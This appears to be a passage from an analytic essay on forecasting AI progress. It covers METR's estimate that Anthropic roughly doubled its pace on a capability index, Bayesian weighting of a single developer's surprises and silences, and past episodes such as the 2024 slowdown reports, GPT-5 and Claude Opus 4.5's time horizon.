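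On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The staff who worked on the project disagreed in their overall judgements, but most thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

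METR's estimate is too high for Mythos Preview alone to explain. According to the same discussion on Todd's blog, the model represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months, which put it 3.8 months ahead of the old trend. If Anthropic had then returned to its old pace, it would have made 15.8 months of progress in a year, for a slope ratio of 1.3. METR's central estimate of 1.9 requires nearly 11 extra months, about three times what Mythos Preview added, and even the bottom of METR's interval requires six.

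METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This weakens the idea that Anthropic merely started building larger models, since larger models normally need more compute to train. It doesn't rule the idea out, because a company whose total compute grows steadily can still put more of it into one large training run.

Epoch AI had found an industry-wide speed-up, which it dated to April 2024. METR's estimate describes a later one, because nearly all of its baseline comes after that date. If both estimates are right, Anthropic doubled a pace that was already fast.

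### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had given a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, the figures differ because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them under code names. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

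For the estimate to rise, the unreleased models had to score higher than the trend in the released ones implied. If they had continued at 1.7 times the old pace, the estimate would still be 1.7. Suppose the released models covered the first nine months after October 2025 and the unreleased ones the next three. Nine months at 1.7 times the old pace equal 15.3 months at the old pace, and twelve months at 1.9 times equal 22.8. The last three months would then have added 7.5 months of progress, a pace 2.5 times the old one.

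That calculation relies too heavily on small differences between noisy estimates, since 1.7 is well inside METR's interval. However, METR listed reasons why it might be underestimating the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

The choice of dates could produce a similar difference even with no change in research. A chart can place a released model at its release date, but an unreleased model has only an earlier date, such as the end of its training. Suppose Alder makes 20.4 months of ordinary progress in a year when measured by release dates, a ratio of 1.7. If an analyst instead dates the last model by the end of its training, two months earlier, the same progress appears to take ten months and the ratio becomes 2.0. Comparing released and unreleased models fairly requires the same kind of date for both.

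The unreleased models matter more for choosing between explanations than for the move from 1.7 to 1.9. Mythos Preview alone could have been a fluke, but several later models above the old trend are much harder to dismiss, as Zvi argued. Public models have since supported the same conclusion. Within two weeks of METR's report, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored the equivalent of roughly 171 on the September scale. That is a gain of 21 points since the end of 2025, or 24 points a year, about the same as Anthropic's pace up to Fable 5.

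The Opus line may have sped up too. Epoch AI's November comparison placed Opus 5.5 close behind GPT-6 Astra. If the gap is two points, Opus 5.5 stands at about 164 on the September scale. The Opus line would then have gained more than six points in the 117 days after Opus 4.8, or nearly 20 a year, compared with 15 a year over the previous half-year. The two-point gap is a guess and the period is short, but we wouldn't expect this gain if only the new, larger line had improved.

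### How much was AI's doing

Infobae reports that METR attributed, with great uncertainty, about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, and alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

This doesn't contradict what Anthropic said in April. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, when Anthropic was developing the methods behind Mythos Preview, and that AI's contribution had grown since. Staff told METR that AI still helped mainly as an assistant to human researchers, though there were signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

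By October, employees estimated in informal Slack polls that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Under the formula from April, a 12-fold productivity boost implies a 1.6-fold speedup in progress, close to the 1.7 implied by METR's attribution. The agreement means little, though. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. The employees also compared their productivity with what it would be without AI, while METR's baseline is a period when they already used it.

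In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Outsiders who relied on Anthropic's public account that summer would therefore have underestimated its pace.

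Outside readers still can't check most of METR's evidence because of Anthropic's redactions to METR's report of about 100 pages. Zvi thought METR was implying that its full case was stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together.

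### A slow baseline and easy-to-check tasks

A slope ratio can be high because the recent pace is fast or because the earlier pace was slow. METR warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change. Public scores give some idea of how much this could matter. On Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic led in mid-2024 but had fallen behind by the end of 2025:

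| | Mid-2024 to end of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's best model | 13.3 points a year | 25.0 points a year |
| Public frontier | 16.7 points a year | 14.8 points a year |

Anthropic's ratio is 1.9. This matches METR's estimate partly by coincidence, since the periods and indexes differ. If Anthropic had kept up with the frontier in the earlier period, its baseline would have been 16.7 points a year and its ratio 1.5. On these figures, a little under half of the apparent speed-up was recovery from a slow period.

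In November, Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra. Catching up can't explain this, because by then Anthropic was making gains that no rival's released model had made.

METR's other main caveat is that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that software or a language model can grade, as opposed to "messy" ones that are harder to define (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). A company that uses AI to produce many checkable training tasks could raise its AECI quickly while improving more slowly at setting research priorities or judging a vague proposal. METR also considered the opposite error, since growth in AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

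Anthropic very probably sped up on the kind of work that benchmarks measure, though its pace could have increased to well below or above double what it was. The case for this speedup no longer depends on Mythos Preview.

### The same months at other companies

In the eleven months from October 2025 to 1 September 2026, the public frontier gained 12.5 points, close to the 12.8 it would have gained at its trend of 14 points a year. If the whole field had accelerated as Anthropic did, to 1.9 times that pace, the gain would have been about 24 points.

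GPT-6 Astra raised the frontier by another 3.5 points two days later, so the exact result depends on the date. Even so, 16 points is much closer to the old pace than to a doubling. The same uneven timing affects each company's record:

| Best released model | Gain in 2025 | First half of 2026, yearly rate | Slope ratio | Slope ratio if measured to 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15.7 | 25.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
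| OpenAI | 12.4 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Google | 17.9 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Public frontier | 12.4 | 14.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

This comparison is like for like because it uses released models from every company, the same edition of one index and the same dates. Anthropic has the highest ratio in both columns. Nothing in the table suggests that OpenAI or Google doubled its pace, and the average of the three companies' best scores rose slightly more slowly in the first half of 2026 than in 2025. METR's 1.9 is not directly comparable with the frontier's 1.2, because METR used a different index and included unreleased models.

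Over a longer period, OpenAI may have sped up modestly, depending on which model the earlier period starts from. It gained about 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which is 1.3 times its pace from o1 to GPT-5 but 0.9 times its pace from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

The frontier did seem to be advancing faster in November. Fable 5.2 brought the frontier's gain since October 2025 to about 21 points on the September scale, or 19 points a year, which is 1.3 times the earlier pace. But Anthropic made Fable 5.2, so using it to confirm that Anthropic's acceleration had spread to the field would count the same company twice. The composition effect in Todd's revenue figures is a similar problem.

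Released models also lag behind progress inside OpenAI or Google. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before it announced the model, and many customers waited longer for anything comparable. OpenAI's agents began to work more hours than its researchers only in June, so models that benefited from the extra work may not have been ready by September. Outsiders could easily miss a real speed-up. At the end of May, the Opus models showed almost no sign of one, though METR later concluded that Anthropic had been improving faster since October.

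### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's November figures on research tasks come from inside the company, so they aren't affected by the delay between building a model and releasing it. Naam also uses them to claim that the length of tasks AI can handle is growing more slowly than expected from METR's trend.

The findings that Anthropic had doubled its pace and that OpenAI had barely moved rest on different measurements. METR measured how fast benchmark scores rose over a year, on tasks chosen by evaluators. Over four months, Naam measured how long a task AI could handle, on whatever tasks researchers assigned, so harder assignments could hide an improvement. Benchmarks can overstate progress, because a model can improve at them without becoming much more useful for messy research.

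If someone collected the same figures at Anthropic, they might find the same pattern as at OpenAI, with slow growth on assigned tasks alongside fast growth in AECI. Or they might find that Anthropic's models had improved faster on both, which would be strong evidence that something had changed at Anthropic and not at OpenAI. Naam's objection is therefore better evidence about what benchmark trends leave out than about which company is moving faster.

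He is also right that a doubled AECI slope shouldn't be read as a doubling of useful research. METR's caveats about well-specified tasks are consistent with this, and the weak results on judgement that Kinniment and colleagues reported later in November support it.

### Would the same cause work elsewhere?

The scores can't show whether Anthropic's rivals were about to accelerate too. That depends largely on what caused Anthropic's speed-up. If METR is right that AI assistance explains most of it, other companies could benefit in the same way. OpenAI, for example, has strong models of its own and many agents working for its researchers. If AI generally became better at helping with AI research, that improvement would eventually become part of the common component of progress.

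Some of the evidence suggests that Anthropic had an advantage its rivals didn't share. A surge in chips would have been the most obvious cause of a field-wide speed-up, but METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. Anthropic also said its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. He would have had little reason to withhold the details if he thought OpenAI and Google already had the same methods.

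Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is evidence of what it believed, and companies often overestimate the value of their secrets. Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares, which gave it commercial reasons for confidentiality. Still, the stated reason is hard to reconcile with the view that every leading developer had already sped up in the same way.

In the same statement, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy. The analysis could narrow the range of estimates for Anthropic, especially if it gave dates for the unreleased models and used a fixed set of tests. Forecasters would need the same calculation from OpenAI's and Google's internal scores, and METR's November assessment covered only Anthropic.

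## How much should one release, delay or silence change a forecast about the field?

A forecaster who learns that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, but has no comparable information about OpenAI or Google, has reason to raise a forecast for the whole field by less than Anthropic's full speedup. Whatever helped Anthropic may be helping its rivals too, but Anthropic's pace alone doesn't show that they have sped up as much. There is a standard way to calculate the adjustment, but it depends on two numbers that nobody has measured well.

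### The weight of one surprise

Suppose a forecaster expects Alder to gain 14 points this year, like every other developer, and it gains 24. The surprise, *d*, is 10 points a year, and it has two parts:

*d = c + u*

Here *c* is the change in the rate that all developers share, and *u* is the part specific to Alder. Before the news, the forecaster's best guess for each is zero. Suppose *c* has a standard deviation of *τ* points a year and *u* has one of *s*, so their variances are *τ²* and *s²*. If the two are independent, the variance of *d* is *τ² + s²*, and the common part contributes *τ²* of that. The best estimate divides the surprise in the same proportion:

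*expected c = d × τ² / (τ² + s²)*

This is exact if *c* and *u* follow bell curves. Otherwise it is still the best estimate that is proportional to *d*.

The inputs in the following examples are illustrative. With *τ* = 2 and *s* = 4, the weight is 4/20, or a fifth, so Alder's 10-point surprise implies 2 points for the field and raises the forecast for everyone else from 14 points a year to 16. The forecaster remains nearly as unsure as before, since the standard deviation of *c* falls only from 2 to 1.8.

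Several developers are better evidence than one because their individual luck partly cancels out. When the surprises of *n* developers are averaged, *s²* becomes *s²/n*. If four developers beat expectations by an average of 10 points, the weight is 4/(4 + 4), or one half, and the forecast for the field should rise by 5 points.

Dividing by *n* assumes that the developer-specific parts are independent of one another. They may not be. Four companies might all have tuned their models to the same benchmark, or a revision of the index might have raised all four scores at once. If the developer-specific parts have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, *s²/n* becomes *s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n*, and extra developers add much less:

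| Developers averaging 10 points above forecast | Implied change for the field, independent | Implied change, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 3.1 |

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of developers would imply a change of only 3.3 points.

The 2025 gains given earlier for eight developers support the value of *s*. Their standard deviation was about 5 points, some of it due to release timing. The evidence for *τ* is much thinner, because the field's pace has clearly changed only once or twice since 2022. Someone who thinks such changes are common should use a larger *τ* and react more to each surprise.

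Measurement error lowers the weight further, because its variance adds to *s²*. If two scores each have an independent error of 1.8 points, a rate measured over half a year has an error of about 5 points a year. The 10-point surprise then implies a change of less than 1 point for the field. Over two years, the error shrinks to 1.3 points a year, and the implied change is 1.9 points.

The weight applies only to the field's rate of progress. If Alder's new model beats everyone else's, the public frontier rises by the full margin that day, whatever the forecaster concludes about Birch and Cedar.

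### Silence and delay

When a developer releases nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new odds that it has slowed down. They equal the odds before the silence multiplied by how much more likely the silence would be in a slowdown than in normal times.

Suppose Birch's records arrive at random, every four months on average in normal times and every eight in a slowdown. The chance of no record in *t* months is *e^(−t/4)* normally and *e^(−t/8)* in a slowdown. Six months without a record therefore has a 22 percent chance normally and a 47 percent chance in a slowdown, which makes it about 2.1 times as likely in a slowdown. A forecaster who had put the chance of a slowdown at 20 percent should raise it to about 35 percent.

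Now suppose there is an even chance that Birch is withholding its models, whether or not there is a slowdown. If it is, silence is certain. The chance of six silent months becomes 61 percent normally and 74 percent in a slowdown, and the ratio falls to 1.2. The forecaster should raise the probability of a slowdown only from 20 percent to 23 percent.

Waiting longer adds little evidence. On these assumptions, the ratio peaks at 1.21 after about seven months and then falls, because a long silence mostly shows that Birch is withholding something. Companies don't hold models back forever, so a silence of several years would be stronger evidence than these assumptions imply.

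The result depends on why companies withhold models. OpenAI's delays in 2026 came partly from worries about what its models could do. If Birch withholds half the time when progress is normal but only a fifth of the time in a slowdown, six silent months slightly favour normal progress, by 1.06 to 1. Random arrivals are a poor description of a company that has regularly released a record-setting model every four months, so six silent months from it are a much stronger sign that something has changed.

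An announced delay is different from unexplained silence. Once Birch confirms that it is holding a finished model, the lack of a release is equally likely whether its research is fast or slow, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Any remaining evidence is in the stated reason. For example, "it scored below target" and "it is too good at hacking" have nearly opposite implications.

All of this concerns Birch, and concluding that the field has slowed takes a further step. By the simple calculation, Google's 175 days without a new record in 2026 would favour a slowdown at Google by about 2 to 1, yet the public frontier kept advancing for most of that time. Silence from several companies is more informative. If a slowdown would affect everyone, six months of silence from four companies favours one by 20 to 1, provided the silences are independent and each company is known to release whatever it has.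 If each has an even chance of withholding, the ratio falls to 2.1 to 1, the same as for one company known to release whatever it has. If they are all withholding for the same reason, such as a new law, even 2.1 to 1 is too high.

### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that three leading developers were getting diminishing returns from their most expensive new models. NDTV carried the story as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. Two people with knowledge of the matter said that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, had missed the company's performance target. They considered it a smaller step than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Three people said that an upcoming version of Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than the previous Opus, but by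 less than it should have been given its size and cost.

Anthropic had also deleted wording from its website that promised Opus 3.5 "later this year". The company called the deletion a marketing decision in a reply that Willison (2024) reproduced. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still planned to release the model but gave no date. He also conceded that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, are only "empirical regularities". He would bet that they will continue, but he was not certain.

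In *The AI Wall*, Siegler thought the most interesting part was that all the competitors seemed to be hitting the same wall at once. He had a point, because with the illustrative numbers above, three independent developers get a weight of 0.43, more than twice that of one. Based on the article alone, a forecaster had good reason to expect slower progress.

The expected change in pace didn't come in the twelve months after the report. According to Epoch AI's September scores, OpenAI's best released model improved by 13.7 points in that time, Google's by 13.2 and Anthropic's by 12.6, all close to the trend of 14 points a year.

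The reporting still seems to have been accurate. Orion was almost certainly the model OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which scored lower than o1. Anthropic's next Opus was Opus 4, in May 2025, and no Claude 3.5 Opus appears in Epoch AI's table. GPT-4.5 scored two points above the trend for models without reasoning, though its own score was used to calculate that trend. The insiders had complained about how little improvement they got for the money.

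All three companies struggled because pretraining ever larger models on ever more text was yielding weaker returns. But pretraining was only one source of progress. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models two months before Bloomberg's report, which mentioned them near the end and added that Google was working on something similar. A month after the report, OpenAI demonstrated o3, with surprisingly strong results. A forecaster could have treated the three setbacks as strong evidence about pretraining and still asked what else the companies were trying.

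### GPT-5

According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, o1 and o3 then convinced many people that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near, but in the second half of 2025 they came to expect it later than they had before reasoning models existed. GPT-5's reception in August was part of that shift.

In *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called GPT-5 barely better than Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier. He noted that bettors on Polymarket had cut OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August from 75 percent to 14 within an hour. They were judging OpenAI against its rivals, and a company can lose its lead when the field is moving quickly. GPT-5 led the ECI by two and a half points at the end of August, though the bettors may have had another ranking in mind.

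Marcus also concluded that pure scaling isn't the path to AGI. His main argument, which predates GPT-5, is that language models fail on problems unlike those in their training data, and he cited a new Arizona State University study in support. A capability trend can't refute that argument, and GPT-5's launch added little to it.

Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, also reasoned from more than one release. He argued that companies had turned to *post-training*, which refines a pretrained model, because pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains, and that the gains from post-training are narrower. This claim concerns a cause that all developers share, so if true, it would deserve far more weight than a disappointing launch. Newport thought readers could safely ignore the technology companies' grander claims for now.

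GPT-5 was close to the trend. Epoch AI's fitted line passes through 150.1 on the day of GPT-5's release, and the model scores 150.0. This match slightly overstates how well the trend predicted GPT-5, because Epoch fitted the line a year later and included GPT-5 in the fit. A fairer test uses only the five record-setting reasoning models released before it, from o1-mini to o3-pro. A straight line through their September scores rises 14.4 points a year and predicts 150.5 for 7 August 2025, half a point above GPT-5's actual score.

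So the surprise was close to zero, and it gave almost no reason to forecast a slowdown, however heavily one weights the release. People were disappointed because they had expected more from a model named GPT-5. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts that the *Wall Street Journal* reported a delay to GPT-5 in December 2024, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February, and that he announced a further delay in April. Anyone who counted the months without a GPT-5 as silence would have seen growing evidence of a slowdown, even though OpenAI set new records with o3 and o3-pro during the wait.

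A second apparent sign of decline came seven weeks after GPT-5's launch. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than its immediate predecessor, which had not been true of any earlier GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that this seemed to confirm the headlines about the death of scaling.

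Epoch AI concluded instead that the methods behind reasoning models let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller model. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much computing power on pretraining as on post-training. The new methods let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model that once took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now take $20 million and $2 million. Applying them to a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken experiments and data that OpenAI, under pressure from rivals, didn't have time for.

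The estimate also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. These figures are rough and come from press reports, but they suggest the smaller run reflected a change of method. Epoch expected this change to be temporary because post-training compute was growing too fast to stay small for much more than a year.

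Ryan Greenblatt, the forecaster on Redwood Research's blog, had made a more careful update in August. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to 15, and by the start of 2033 from 50 to 45. He lowered both even though time horizons had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical 210 days, because he had thought much faster progress was quite possible. It might have been enough for an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

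Greenblatt predicted a doubling time of about 170 days from then on. At that rate, METR's revised figure for GPT-5 would grow to 7.5 hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was about 12 hours, but its range of 5 to 66 hours includes 7.5.

### Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon

The mood changed again within months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says he published an explanation of why experts had grown more pessimistic about fast progress just as that pessimism was ending. He credits the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" in October, and two months later wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession.

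METR's first estimate of the model's 50% time horizon was 289 minutes, about twice GPT-5's. One forecaster who had bet that horizons would level off below eight hours conceded that he would probably lose. Others thought people were reading far too much into one measurement. Its uncertainty range of 110 to 1,268 minutes covers three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months.

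One critic checked Opus 4.5's 50 percent time horizon against its other scores. He assumed that Opus had improved as fast as Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model did from version 4 to 4.5, and worked out when Opus should have reached its reported scores. Opus 4.5 was 1.3 months ahead of schedule on the ECI and about on schedule on a coding test. On METR's tasks, it was a month behind at the 80 percent success rate but 4.5 months ahead at 50 percent. He concluded that the 50 percent horizon was the outlier and that 190 to 210 minutes was more realistic. The check is sensible, though Opus and Sonnet may not improve at the same rate.

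Other critics pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks that take a person between one and four hours, many of them in cybersecurity, so a company that trained its models on similar exercises could raise their horizon a lot. A defender replied that most of Opus 4.5's gains were on tasks of four to sixteen hours. This answers the criticism, but the model also succeeded more often on those tasks than on tasks of two to four hours. That result conflicts with the curve METR fits, which assumes that success falls as tasks get longer.

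Better data arrived two months later. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of them. The new estimates changed the size of the jump more than the height of the peak:

| | First estimate | January 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
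| Range for Opus 4.5 | 110 to 1,268 | 170 to 729 |
| Implied doubling time between them | 102 days | 188 days |

Opus 4.5's estimated horizon rose, so the critic's 200 minutes now looked too low, though it was still within the range. GPT-5's estimate rose much more, so the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, which had looked like a sharp acceleration, now matched the pace since 2019. Part of the surprise in November had come from underestimating GPT-5, the older model.

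Opus 4.5 also showed little sign of a leap on the ECI, a broad index. It scored 150.0, level with GPT-5 and about four points below the frontier's trend on its release date. Its strength was in long programming tasks, which are what excited its users and what METR mostly measures.

Even so, those who took Opus 4.5 as news about the whole field turned out to be largely right about agents. Seventeen days after its release, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and METR estimated that model's time horizon at around six hours. Both companies had clearly been working on the same thing, so much of what looked specific to Anthropic was shared. The forecaster who gave Opus 4.5 a weight of a fifth would have needed to revise again before Christmas, as the formula should require when a second developer confirms the first.

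### When one release deserves more weight

One verified success by any developer is enough to show that AI can do a certain thing. Wiblin includes among the year's evidence an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and that result would stand even if every other company's models failed. A first success doesn't show how reliable or expensive the ability is, though. A failure is less conclusive evidence about what AI can do. Marcus reported that GPT-5 had trouble with the rules of chess, but that doesn't prove the next model will.

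A release deserves more weight, too, if rivals can copy what made it better. Suppose they eventually copy a fraction *k* of the developer-specific part. The expected effect on them is then

*d × (τ² + ks²) / (τ² + s²)*

With the earlier numbers and *k* = ½, a 10-point surprise moves the forecast for the other developers by 6 points instead of 2. OpenAI's reasoning models are the best example of such copying, since its main American rivals matched o1 within about seven months. Copying raises the followers' level once but doesn't permanently speed up their progress, and it doesn't raise the public frontier until someone improves on the original.

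Unusually good data, such as dated scores for unreleased models like those Anthropic showed METR, remove much of the measurement error and the uncertainty about withheld models, but they can't reduce *s*. With *τ* = 2 and *s* = 4, even a perfect measurement of one company has a weight of only a fifth. Evidence about the *cause* of a company's surprise can help more. If the records showed that cheaper chips explained all of it, and everyone could buy those chips, the forecaster should count nearly all of the surprise as common.

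### Reading a new release

1. Before looking at the scores, write down what the developer's own trend predicts for that date. Ignore the model's name and the company's promises.
2. Establish what the company released: its best model, a cheaper one, or a version that only some customers can use. Compare it with the same kind of model, on one edition of one index.
3. Subtract the prediction from the score. If the difference is within the measurement error, stop here and leave the forecast alone.
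4. Look for a cause, and ask whether other developers share it. Catching up with rivals and a change in release timing both count as developer-specific.
5. Check what the other leading developers released in the same months, then apply the weight for one developer or for several.
6. Ask separately whether the model did something that no AI had done before, or used a method that others can copy.
7. If there was no release, estimate how likely the silence would be with normal progress, including the chance that the company is withholding a model. Set a date for checking again.
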